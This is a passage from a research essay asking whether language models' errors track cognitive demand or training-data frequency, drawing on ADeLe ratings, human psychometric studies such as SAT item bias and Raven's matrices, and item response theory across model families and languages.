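The rubric for atypicality asks how unlikely a task is to appear in sources such as the Internet, textbooks and tests, and how unlikely it is that anyone has seen and memorized this exact item. Its examples show what the levels mean:

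| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | "What is 2 + 2?" |
| 1 | The derivative of sin(x) |
| 2 | 21251 + 2835 |
| 3 | Adding a 16-digit number to a 17-digit one |
| 4 | A puzzle about which of five people are liars |
| 5 | Designing 20 Formula 1 circuits in the shapes of constellations |

The additions at levels 0, 2 and 3 become rarer as the level rises, but they also require more steps. If a model fails the longest addition, the problem's high atypicality will look like the cause even if the real cause is the number of digits. The scale can therefore make an effect of demand look like an effect of familiarity.

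It is also too coarse to detect many of the frequency effects described earlier. A rater would presumably give 23 × 18 and 24 × 18 the same atypicality, since both are ordinary multiplications that few people have memorized. The demand ratings would be the same too. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes them as the requirements a fully competent solver has to meet, and such a solver needs nothing more to multiply by 23 than by 24. If a model got one product right and the other wrong, none of the 19 ratings could explain the difference.

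GPT-4o had to rate atypicality without searching any corpus, and some of its ratings look wrong. One item gives a short biography of the film director Lotte Reiniger and asks where she lived from 1980 to 1981. The human raters gave it a 3 for atypicality, but GPT-4o gave it a 5 and then answered the question correctly. Under the rubric, anything found in a standard test or benchmark should be rated below 5. Every item in ADeLe comes from a benchmark, but GPT-4o gave 60 of them a 5.

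When the other ratings are correlated with familiarity, errors like these make familiarity look less important than it is, as with the noisy counts discussed earlier. The small loss from leaving out atypicality could mean that familiarity matters little or that atypicality measures it poorly.

### Rarity inside the demand ratings

Even without atypicality, the ratings contain some information about how common an item is. The knowledge scales are based on schooling, with elementary school at level 1, high school at level 3 and graduate study at level 5. Far more people write about high-school physics than about string theory, so a higher knowledge rating usually means the relevant facts appear in fewer documents. The scale for everyday knowledge runs from what everyone in a society knows to customs in many different cultures.

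Zhou and colleagues intend the levels to reflect how many people you would need to ask to find one who can answer. At level 3, a group of 1,000 people should have a 95% chance of including such a person, which means about 3 people in 1,000 can answer. At level 5, about 3 in 100,000 can. For an isolated fact, the level is close to a measure of how rarely people write about it.

The rating that mattered most for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models may also partly reflect rarity. It measures how much an item requires someone to recognize what they know and don't know, and people are more likely to be unsure about obscure subjects.

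This does not mean that the demand ratings are frequency ratings. Logical reasoning and abstraction were also among the six most important ratings overall, and it is harder to see how rarity could explain why they predict success. But the 0.827 estimates how well demand predicts success together with some of the factors that usually accompany it, rather than alone.

A better test would add real counts from training text to the 19 ratings. Zhou and colleagues couldn't do this for their 15 models, because the developers haven't published the training data. Researchers could run ADeLe on Olmo 3, whose training text is public, and compare items that have nearly the same ratings but different counts. There should be plenty of these, since Zhou and colleagues made a lighter version of ADeLe by dropping about 62% of the items, mostly because their ratings were so similar to those of other items.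 The items compared would also have to match on answer format and number of digits. If Olmo 3 still failed the rarer ones more often, the demand ratings would be missing an effect of frequency.

### Rating the puzzles and OMEGA

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to reinterpret published claims about whether language models can reason. They rated 12 benchmarks and concluded that something other than reasoning makes many of them hard. For example, developers often cite scores on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, as evidence of reasoning. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, has higher knowledge ratings than the full set but slightly lower reasoning ratings. The Diamond questions may be harder for models because they require more expertise or because the facts are rarer, and these ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

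Zhou and colleagues then rated the puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues had used. Reasoning ratings stayed around the middle of the scale as the puzzles got bigger, while volume varied widely. They concluded that the collapse in the models' accuracy was an ordinary decline along a logistic curve, mainly because the puzzles took longer.

Their own scale can be used to check this. The Tower of Hanoi takes about eight times as many moves with eight disks as with five. Since each level of volume is a tenfold increase in time, the three extra disks add about 0.9 of a level. On the standard logistic curve, accuracy would fall only from 97% to 93%, but Claude's fell almost to zero. A curve for one repetitive puzzle might be steeper than one for a mixture of items, but to produce that drop it would have to be seven or eight times as steep as the standard curve.

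Volume also doesn't explain why Claude failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Zhou and colleagues note that River Crossing has higher ratings for understanding other minds, because the solver must track which characters can be together. Atypicality, attention and comprehension also varied widely among the puzzles, so any of these could have contributed.

On OMEGA, models were less accurate on harder versions of problems they had practiced. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to familiarity, because the two sets of problems had almost the same ratings except that the harder versions were rated more atypical.

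This explanation is doubtful because Sun and colleagues deliberately made the harder versions more complex. GPT-4o may have rated the complex versions as more unusual without accounting for the extra reasoning they require. It also had no information about which problems the model had been trained on during reinforcement learning, the kind of familiarity OMEGA was designed to vary.

Both explanations were proposed after the results were public, and they rest on comparing average ratings with known scores. With 18 scales to choose from, at least one will usually change in the direction that fits the results. A more convincing test would be to rate a new puzzle at several sizes, predict a model's accuracy at each size, and only then run the model.

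### Whether errors follow human difficulty

In an earlier *Nature* study, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models fail the items that people find hard. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transforming text. They chose a measure of human difficulty for each task, such as the number of carries for addition, the number of letters for anagrams and the popularity of the city in the question for geography.

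Models generally did better on items that people found easier. But even the larger, more heavily trained models made mistakes on easy items, so users could not safely stop checking the answers at any level of difficulty.

The agreement with human difficulty fits both accounts because the measures of difficulty were very different. Carrying is a cognitive demand, so errors that increase with the number of carries support the demand account, although sums with more carries also tend to have longer numbers. A city's popularity is close to a measure of frequency, and both models and people could fail on obscure cities because they have read less about them.

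The mistakes on easy items are harder to explain by cognitive demand, at least if the number of carries or letters captures what an item requires. They could come from rare numbers or words, but Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues did not compare the mistakes with counts of those numbers or words in training text. Some could also come from tokenization, since anagrams require a model to work with individual letters.

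## Word frequency and cultural familiarity in human tests

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared models' mistakes with what people find hard, but psychologists disagree about why people find things hard. Adults are slower and make more mistakes on 9 + 7 than on 2 + 3. This difference, called the problem-size effect, could arise because larger sums take more work or because people have practiced them less.

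Ashcraft and Christy (1995), in *The Frequency of Arithmetic Facts in Elementary Texts*, counted the basic additions and multiplications in school textbooks for grades 1 to 6. Problems with numbers above 5 appeared at most half as often as those with numbers from 2 to 5. They offer this as a partial explanation of the problem-size effect. Frequency can hardly be the whole explanation, because problems with 0 and 1 were also fairly rare, and presumably few people find 7 + 0 hard. Textbook authors may also include fewer problems with large numbers because children find them hard.

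The number of steps could matter as well. LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) point out in *Selection of procedures in mental addition* that explanations of the effect usually assumed that adults remember every answer. An adult who works out 9 + 7 as 10 + 6 takes more steps than one who remembers that 2 + 3 is 5.

Tian, Braithwaite and Siegler found that addition problems in three leading US textbook series pair two decimals more often than a whole number and a decimal, while multiplication problems more often pair a whole number with a decimal. They argue that textbook problems shape what children learn. If pairing a whole number with a decimal were hard in itself, it should be hard in both operations. But the operations also differ in their demands, because 3 + 0.24 requires lining up the decimal points and 3 × 0.24 doesn't.

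### Invented sums

Zbrodoff (1995), in *Why is 9+7 harder than 2+3*, asked people to judge whether letter sums that nobody had practiced were true. For example, A + 2 = C is true because C is two letters after A. At first people had to count through the alphabet, so adding 4 took more steps than adding 2, but with practice they could remember the answers.

*A holographic model of frequency and interference* (Rutledge-Taylor, Pyke and West, 2010) describes the four experiments and reanalyzes the response times. When practice was unequal, sums that added 2 usually appeared most often (24 times per block of problems), followed by sums that added 3 (16 times) and 4 (8 times).

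| Experiment | Sums | Practice | Zbrodoff's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each letter always goes with the same number | Unequal, short | Frequency could explain the problem-size effect |
| 2 | Same | Unequal, long | Frequency alone could not explain the effect |
| 3 | Two letters, each with 2, 3 and 4 | Unequal, long | Larger sums stayed slower |
| 4 | Same as 3 | Equal, long | No problem-size effect remained |

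Experiments 3 and 4 used the same sums, so the difference between them is good evidence that frequency matters. But in experiment 2, response times converged even though some sums had appeared three times as often as others. Rutledge-Taylor and colleagues suggest that people had learned to ignore the number. If A only appears with 2, people only need to remember that A goes with C. People answered faster in experiment 2, taking about 600 milliseconds compared with 1,000 in the last two experiments.

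Frequency therefore had a lasting effect only when similar sums competed. This effect resembles BERT's errors on verbs whose wrong form was more common.

Experiment 4 also fits poorly with a simple version of the demand account. Counting from A to E takes twice as many steps as counting from A to C, but after enough practice, people took no longer to solve A + 4 than A + 2. A difficulty rating based on counting steps would therefore be accurate for beginners but not for people who had memorized the answers.

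In experiment 4, the sums that added 3 did stay slower. Zbrodoff missed this by fitting a straight line to the times for adding 2, 3 and 4, which comes out flat when the middle time is highest. Rutledge-Taylor and colleagues attribute the delay to shared answers. With A and B as the only letters, A + 3 and B + 2 both give D, while A + 4 and B + 3 both give E. Both sums that add 3 therefore share an answer with another sum, but only one of the two that add 2 does, and only one of the two that add 4. Neither the number of steps nor the frequency of the sums would have predicted this delay.

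### Rare words, and puzzles without words

Word frequency is a good guide to difficulty in vocabulary tests. *Word Frequency and Word Difficulty* (Breland, 1996) compared word counts from four collections of text with a ranking of words by difficulty in such tests. The correlations were high for all four collections, though some words were easier or harder than their frequency predicted.

Part of the problem may be that test-takers don't read what is in the collection. *The College Board Vocabulary Study* (Breland, Jenkins and Jones, 1994) therefore based its word counts on the kinds of material that high-school and first-year college students read, using sources such as curriculum guides and reading lists.

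As with factual questions for language models, both accounts predict these correlations, since people have to come across a word to learn it.

Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test, uses no words. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from eight options. In one example, every row has a diamond, a triangle and a square, along with one dark, one striped and one clear line. The lines within a row all run in the same direction. The test-taker must find all three rules to be sure of the answer.

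Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, sorted the problems by the number and type of rules. In their first experiment, with 12 students, the number of rules explained 57% of the variation in error rates between problems. This count left out rules that keep something constant within a row, which made little difference to errors. Goldhammer, Naumann and Greiff (2015) tested 230 people and also found that the number of rules helped explain difficulty.

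These are some of the error rates from Carpenter and colleagues' two experiments:

| Rules in the problem | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One steady progression, such as 1, 2, 3 squares | 6% | 9% |
| One rule that adds or subtracts figures | 17% | 13% |
| One rule that spreads three values across a row | 29% | 25% |
| Two rules that spread three values | 29% | 21% |
| Two rules of different types | 48% | 54% |
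| Three rules that spread three values | 66% | 77% |

This is some of the best human evidence for the demand account, but the problems differ in more than the number of rules. Going from one to two rules of the same type made no difference to errors in the first experiment, and errors were slightly lower with two in the second. Errors rose sharply with three, but some or all of those problems also had figures that misled people about which parts belonged together. The same is true of the problems with two different rules. Misleading figures are a cognitive demand too, so this weakens the case for measuring demand by counting rules more than it weakens the demand account.

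Carpenter and colleagues think that people also have to keep track of what they have worked out so far. They taught 45 students a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle described earlier. The method requires remembering a series of goals. Errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with errors on Raven's matrices. Since all the students had learned the method, differences in their ability to find one can't explain much of this correlation.

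Familiarity could still affect how hard the items in Raven's matrices are. A progression from one to three squares is like ordinary counting, and most people have probably had less practice with the other rules. Carpenter and colleagues instead suggest that progressions are easy because people only have to compare two figures at a time. Nobody can count how often a person has seen each kind of pattern, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

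### Items that are harder for one group

Psychologists can also compare groups of people who have had different experiences. One group may do worse on an item only because it does worse on the whole test, so researchers look for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is harder for one group than for another when their overall ability is equal. To test for this, they usually compare people with the same total score.

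Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups take a test, with these results on one item:

| Total score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 of 50 correct (30%) | 8 of 20 correct (40%) |
| Middle | 15 of 30 correct (50%) | 18 of 30 correct (60%) |
| High | 16 of 20 correct (80%) | 40 of 50 correct (80%) |

Group A gets the item right 46% of the time and group B 66% of the time. To calculate DIF, you work out how group A would have done with group B's success rate at each score:

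(50 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.8) / 100 = 54%

The DIF is 46 − 54, or −8 percentage points. The other 12 points of the gap come from group A's lower total scores. This method is called standardization. In *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, Dorans (2010) explains how the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses it on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

### Common words on the SAT

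In 2003, Roy Freedle of ETS claimed that the SAT was culturally biased against African American students. Compared with white students who had the same total score, they did slightly worse on easy verbal items and slightly better on hard ones. Freedle argued that easy items tend to use common words, whose meanings vary between communities, while hard items use rare words that people mostly learn at school. On this view, a common word can still be less familiar to one group in the sense the test requires.

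Freedle proposed giving African American students an extra score based on the harder half of the verbal test. Dorans, who also works at ETS, replied that the supposed benefit came largely from a calculation error. Freedle had divided the number of correct answers by the number of people who attempted the item, instead of by everyone who took the test. If 40% of a group get a late item right but only half of the group reach it, Freedle's method gives that group 80%, while an equally able group that reaches every item gets 40%.

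*Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution* (Dorans and Zeller, 2004) also reports new DIF analyses, whose results were inconsistent with Freedle's. Another problem with a score from the hard half is that differences between groups shrink when nearly everyone fails. Dorans compares this to setting a high-jump bar at eight feet, which would make high-school athletes look no better than their classmates.

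In *Unfair Treatment?*, Santelices and Wilson (2010) repeated Freedle's analysis with newer data and concluded that SAT verbal items do function differently for the two groups. They correlated each item's DIF with the proportion of students who got it right. A negative correlation means African American students did relatively worse on easy items, as Freedle had claimed. The correlations in their four samples ranged from −0.14 to −0.41.

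Dorans points out that both extremes came from the same items, taken by different samples of students in California. With about 900 African American students in a sample, chance could easily produce such a difference. Dorans then analyzed the same 1999 test with nationwide data, including 28,753 African American students, and reported a correlation of −0.18.

That figure isn't directly comparable because Dorans measured difficulty by how many African American students got an item right. An item's DIF is part of that number, which pushes the correlation upward. When difficulty is measured among all students, as Santelices and Wilson did, the correlation in Dorans's table is −0.29. The tendency Freedle described therefore seems real on that edition, although on a 1994 edition the correlation was only −0.02 by Dorans's preferred measure.

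The effect is also small. DIF on the 1999 items had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and never exceeded 9 in either direction. Ten items with a DIF of 10 points each would change a group's average score by one question. ETS had been screening out items with large DIF since the late 1980s, so these tests don't show how large the effect would be without screening.

The correlations also don't test Freedle's explanation, because they are between DIF and difficulty, not DIF and word frequency. Hard items may differ from easy ones in many ways besides word frequency, such as how much reasoning they require.

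### The same test with different content

In *Rugby versus Soccer in South Africa*, Malda, van de Vijver and Temane (2010) wrote two versions of each of five cognitive tests, one with content familiar to Afrikaans children and the other with content familiar to Tswana children. For example, the picture puzzles included a swimming pool in one version and two women cooking porridge in a three-legged pot in the other.

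The 501 children were about nine years old, and each took only one version, in their own language. There were 161 Afrikaans children, 159 Tswana children from a rural area, and 181 Tswana children from a township, who knew more about Afrikaans culture.

The table compares the Afrikaans and rural Tswana children after adjusting for sex, school grade and family wealth. Differences are given in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and a positive number means the Afrikaans children did better.

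| Test | Afrikaans version | Tswana version |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Short-term memory | 0.59 | −0.35 |
| Working memory | 0.77 | −0.29 |
| Reasoning with words | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning with pictures | 1.96 | −0.18 |

A very large gap in picture-reasoning scores disappeared when the pictures changed. The adjustment may be unreliable because the Afrikaans children were far wealthier, but the unadjusted gap also shrank, from 11.7 points on the Afrikaans version to 1.4 on the Tswana version. The Tswana pictures don't seem to have been easier overall, because the township children, who knew both cultures, averaged 18.3 on the Afrikaans version and 17.7 on the Tswana one.

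The rural Tswana children didn't do significantly better than the Afrikaans children on any test, even with Tswana content. This may be because the Tswana version was less one-sided. The Afrikaans children said they knew its words and drawings about as well as the rural Tswana children did.

Malda and colleagues expected familiarity to matter most on the most complex tests. The results for picture reasoning and attention fit this, but content made less difference to reasoning with words than to short-term memory. They suspect that the two versions of the word reasoning test were too similar.

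The children also completed part of the Raven test, which uses abstract shapes that belong to neither culture. The Afrikaans children averaged about 24 and the rural Tswana children about 13, a gap much closer to the one on the Afrikaans pictures than to the one on the Tswana pictures. Children with more experience of printed puzzles may have an advantage even when a test has no words or cultural content.

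This study also shows a weakness of DIF analysis, which can only find items that are unusually hard for a group compared with the rest of the test. Malda and colleagues found significant DIF in 56 of the 212 items, but the effects were small on average. If unfamiliar drawings make every item harder for a group, they also lower its total scores, so comparing children with the same total hides most of the problem.

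### Applying these designs to language models

Researchers could use Malda and colleagues' design with two language models trained on different text. They would write two versions of a reasoning test, each with content that is common in one model's training text and rare in the other's. If one model reasons better and familiarity doesn't matter, that model should lead by about the same amount on both versions. If familiarity matters, its lead should shrink or reverse on the version whose content is common in the other model's training text.

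This would be easier than testing children, because a model can take both versions in separate conversations with no memory of the first, whereas Malda and colleagues had to compare different children on the two versions. Researchers would still need to check that the versions are equally demanding, perhaps with a third model that, like the township children, has had plenty of exposure to both kinds of content.

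Researchers who also want to compute differential item functioning (DIF) should match the models on a separate test with content familiar to both. Matching them on the total score could hide an effect of familiarity, as it probably did in South Africa.

Test designers also have to decide whether familiarity is part of what they want to measure. A vocabulary test is meant to measure knowledge of rare words, so a correlation between difficulty and word frequency is no reason to distrust it. A picture puzzle is meant to measure reasoning, so it shouldn't matter whether a child has seen a three-legged pot. Likewise, a model that doesn't know an obscure person's birthday lacks the knowledge being tested, but a model that adds correctly in base 10 and fails in base 9 may have arithmetic skills that are less general than its base 10 score suggests.

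Researchers can't measure exposure the same way in people and models. They can count how often a word occurs in Olmo 3's training text, but not in everything a person has read. Kuperman and Van Dyke (2013), in *Reassessing Word Frequency as a Determinant of Word Recognition*, warn that corpus counts are a poor measure of how familiar a word is to an individual, especially when people differ in how much they read. Malda and colleagues asked the children what they knew, but some found it hard to separate how well they knew a drawing from how hard the task was.

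Zbrodoff could control how often people saw each sum because the sums were invented, much as researchers control a model's exposure by inserting made-up tasks into its training text. People in the second alphabet experiment saw 2,880 problems, and by the end they solved even the rarest kind about as fast as the others. By contrast, some of the small models that Huang and colleagues trained stopped improving at an invented comparison task during runs with about 50,000 examples. The tasks were different, and the people already knew the alphabet and how to count, so the number of examples that makes an item familiar to a person may leave it unfamiliar to a small model.

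## Whether an item has one difficulty for all models

Researchers who apply item response theory (IRT) to language models usually give each benchmark question a single difficulty for all models, which assumes there is no differential item functioning (DIF) between them. If difficulty tracks training-data frequency, this assumption should fail when models have been trained on different text.

### The two-parameter model

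The logistic curve that earlier illustrated the demand account has the same form as the simplest IRT model, called the Rasch model. The two-parameter model adds a number for how sharply each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1 unit, the chance of success is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. Researchers estimate all three numbers from a table of right and wrong answers, without looking at what the items require.

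Invariance means that an item's estimated difficulty, b, should be the same, up to a change of scale, whichever group takes the test. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, a group with ability 0 gets it right 27% of the time and a group with ability 2 does so 73% of the time, but both results imply the same difficulty.

The scale is arbitrary because the predictions stay the same if you add 3 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every a. Difficulties of −1, 0 and 2 from one group agree with 1, 3 and 7 from another, because doubling the first set and adding 3 gives the second. Difficulties of 1, 7 and 3 would not agree with the first set, because the order of the last two items has changed.

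### Two equally able models with different training text

Suppose models A and B both have an ability of 1, and a history test has 100 questions, each with a difficulty of 1. Both models should score about 50%. But 20 of the questions are about medieval Georgia, and A's training text has many documents on that subject while B's has few. If this makes those questions 1.5 units easier for A and 1.5 units harder for B, A should get about 82% of them right and B about 18%.

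Fitting the two-parameter model to many language models like A would give the Georgian questions a difficulty of −0.5, while fitting it to many like B would give 2.5. Rescaling cannot reconcile these estimates, because the Georgian questions are the easiest on the test for A and the hardest for B.

Fitting both kinds of model together hides the problem. With equal numbers of each, the estimated difficulty is 1, which wrongly predicts 50% accuracy for every model. If nine in ten models resemble A, the estimate falls to about −0.1. A looks more able than B because it scores 56% on the whole test and B scores 44%, but they would tie on a test without Georgia.

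The demand account can explain this example by saying that A knows more about Georgia. It expects models to share an order of difficulty among items that need the same ability, so if a question about Queen Tamar is harder than one about King David for A, it should be harder for B too. The frequency account expects the order to reverse if A's corpus says more about David and B's says more about Tamar. For items on one topic, this gives

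b(item, A) − b(item, B) = k − γ × [log n(item, A) − log n(item, B)]

where n is the number of relevant documents in each model's corpus and k is a constant difference for the topic. The strongest form of the demand account predicts that γ is zero, and the frequency account predicts that it is positive.

### Which models set the difficulties

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, replaced human test-takers with neural networks. They trained 1,000 networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another and 1,000 to judge whether phrases from film reviews are positive. To produce a range of abilities, they trained each network on a random part of the training set, with some labels made wrong. All the networks for a task learned from the same collection, so comparing them could hardly show whether training on different corpora changes an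 item's difficulty. Lalor and colleagues note that the resulting difficulties are meaningful only relative to the population of networks that produced them.

Later researchers used IRT to shorten benchmarks. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used the results of 395 models from a public leaderboard to choose 100 MMLU questions. A new model's answers to these predicted its score on all 14,000 questions to within about 2 percentage points on average. The method worked for the newest models on the leaderboard, and its errors were only slightly larger for 40 models specialized in fields such as biology or finance.

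These results are some evidence that item difficulties are stable across models, but an estimated total score can be right even when the difficulties are wrong. If B knew less about Georgia and more about Norway than its estimated ability implied, the two errors would cancel. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates could get worse if major changes in pretraining data alter which questions models get right.

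*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 such methods, including some based on IRT, on 19 benchmarks. The methods worked well when the new models resembled the old ones. But when they used weaker models to predict the scores of the strongest, most did no better than averaging a model's results on random questions. This may differ from the *tinyBenchmarks* result because the newest models on a leaderboard aren't always the strongest. *Anchor Points* (2023), which predicts answers from correlations between models, also did worse on unusual models.

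Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, predicted a question's difficulty from its text to avoid testing many models on each new question. Their method, amortized calibration, assumes that the wording determines a difficulty that is the same for every model. They fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 172 language models on 22 datasets. The Rasch model predicted held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.83 when each language model had a single ability, and 0.87 when each had a separate ability for each dataset.

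The computing power used in pretraining also predicted a model's ability. Truong and colleagues suggest that ability might therefore measure how well a model matches Internet text, and that difficulty might measure how far a question is from that text. They did not test this idea, and the same results fit the view that difficulty tracks cognitive demand if more computation builds more general abilities.

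In adaptive testing, a program chooses each question according to how the model has done so far. Truong and colleagues found in simulations that this reduced the number of questions needed by 53% on average. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies the method to models partway through pretraining, using difficulties estimated from 102 other models, none of which had gone through post-training. This assumes that the same questions are hard for finished and partly trained models. That is doubtful for some tasks, since Chan and colleagues found that models switch from one shortcut to another as they learn to compare countries.

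### When the models or the language change

A direct test would estimate item difficulties separately for two model families, such as Llama and Qwen, and check each item for differential item functioning (DIF). Such tests are hard to find, but two studies have looked at what happens when the set of models changes.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks, using answers from more than 4,000 models for each benchmark. They sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and tested Qwen3 models, which they had left out of the estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. The broad order of difficulty therefore held for new models, but each average covered a tenth of a benchmark and could hide many questions that were unusually hard for Qwen3.

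*RIDE* (2025) compared the estimated difficulty of maths problems with ratings on a human difficulty scale. The rank correlation was 0.34 when the estimates came from 35 models and 0.28 when they came only from Qwen models. Estimates from fewer models are noisier, so the drop may not mean that the order of difficulty is different for Qwen models.

The clearest evidence of DIF comes from comparing languages rather than model families. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models with under 20 billion parameters the same questions in several languages. The questions came from MGSM, which has grade-school maths problems in 11 languages, and from seven languages of Global MMLU. To put the difficulties on a common scale, the researchers matched each language to English on the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least,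 then tested the rest for DIF.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average change in difficulty | 1.14 units | 1.50 units |

These percentages leave out the most stable items. If none of those had DIF, the MGSM figure would be about 36% of all items. The average change is still large, and would move a model's 50% chance of getting an item right by about 22 percentage points.

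Each model is compared with itself across languages, so differences in architecture or size can't cause the DIF. The comparison varies the language of the question and how much text the model has learned from in that language. Swahili had the most DIF on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the most on MGSM. Both are presumably much rarer in training text than German or Spanish, which fits the frequency account. However, a general shortage of Swahili text would make all the items harder, and the common scale removes that effect. To explain DIF, the shortage would have to affect some items more than others, but Dhar and colleagues did not count the items' words or facts in any corpus. Poor translations and differences in tokenization could also produce DIF.

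*The Masked Advantage* (2026), by contrast, assumes that each question is equally difficult in every language and lets a model's ability vary by language. Comparisons of average ability might still be valid despite the DIF that Dhar and colleagues found if the changes in difficulty cancel out, but conclusions about single questions wouldn't be.

### Different failures after the same pretraining

Models can also fail different items for reasons that have little to do with their pretraining data. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The total scores of two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy was better at ordering adjectives and Smaug was better at logical deduction. Both are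 versions of Meta's Llama-3-70B, so most of their training text was presumably the same.

To find patterns like these, Luo and colleagues placed models and items on a map and fitted

log-odds of success = model's overall ability + item's easiness − distance between model and item

Items about following directions formed two clusters on the map, one where the correct answer was "Yes" and one where it was "No". Many models apparently favored one answer, which makes half of such a task look easy and the other half hard. Across four benchmarks, the clustering was stronger when the researchers scored the probability of an option's letter, such as "B", instead of the probability of its full text.

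These answer preferences can change rankings a lot. Two models' totals differed by 14 correct answers, but removing the estimated effect of the preferences from their scores moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions. A DIF test between model families would have to control for these preferences, or researchers could mistake a tendency to answer "Yes" for an effect of the training text.

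### Models that fail the same items

If items have one order of difficulty, models should tend to fail the same ones. Accurate models also agree by chance, because they are both right most of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes a correction called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. If two models with 90% accuracy made errors independently, they would agree on 82% of items, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agreed on 91% instead, κ would be 0.5.

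Other studies test whether models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on two leaderboards. When both models were wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models.

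*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model was right. The best model must therefore have failed at least 7.9% of the questions that some other model got right. Luck could produce this pattern even if all the models shared one order of difficulty. If 14 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 98% of the time.

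Models rarely all fail the same question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested failed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On seven of those questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong for some of these, in which case accurate models would also agree on an answer marked wrong.

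Frequency alone could make models from different developers fail the same items, so their agreement does not by itself support the demand account. Most developers take much of their text from the same web, and the corpora that Kandpal and colleagues compared had very similar counts of facts. Suppose that a tenfold increase in relevant documents makes an item 0.5 units easier. If one corpus has 1,000 documents about a fact and another has 900, the difference in difficulty is only about 0.02 units, so models trained on these corpora would fail the same rare facts.

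The regressions by Kim, Garg and colleagues don't resolve this, because the main factors they report don't include shared training text. Tieman and Markou (2026) provide slightly more relevant evidence in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how similarly 38 models write by checking how well their answers to open-ended prompts compress together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers, with an average correlation of −0.22 after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Similar writing might come from shared training text, but it could equally come from similar post-training or prompts.

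Models with known differences in their training text are more informative. Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model without the documents for certain questions, which in effect created DIF by changing the corpus, but the change was extreme and the questions covered only facts. Kim, Chung and colleagues trained models on four web corpora but compared scores on whole benchmarks instead of estimating each item's difficulty. Repeating their experiment with IRT on reasoning items, and comparing the changes in difficulty with counts from each corpus, would measure γ directly.

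### Difficulty for people and for models

People and models learn from very different material, so item difficulties should match less closely between people and models than between two similar models. Lalor and colleagues compared their networks with 1,000 people who had answered the same questions. The other results in the table use substitutes for people's answers, such as the number of steps in a solution. All the results are rank correlations with difficulty estimated from models.

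| Test | Human measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | People's answers | 0.41 to 0.50 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | People's answers | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Maths problems in *RIDE* | Rated difficulty | 0.34 |
| GSM8K | Number of steps | 0.49 |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Number of steps | −0.08 |
| MATH | Length of answer | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of answer | −0.28 |

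When Lalor and colleagues split the people into two groups, the item difficulties from the two groups correlated at about 0.99, so noise in the human data doesn't explain the low correlations in the first two rows. People evidently shared an order of difficulty that only partly matched the networks' order.

The last four rows, from Kordi and colleagues, are weaker evidence because the number of steps may be a poor guide to what people find hard. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that people and models differ.

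More capable models may follow the human order of difficulty more closely. In both of Lalor and colleagues' tasks, the more complex kind of network matched the human order better. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) found that, on questions about words such as "all" and "some", the correlation with people was 0.61 for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and 0.03 for an older kind. But the older networks correlated better with people on some other categories, including world knowledge.

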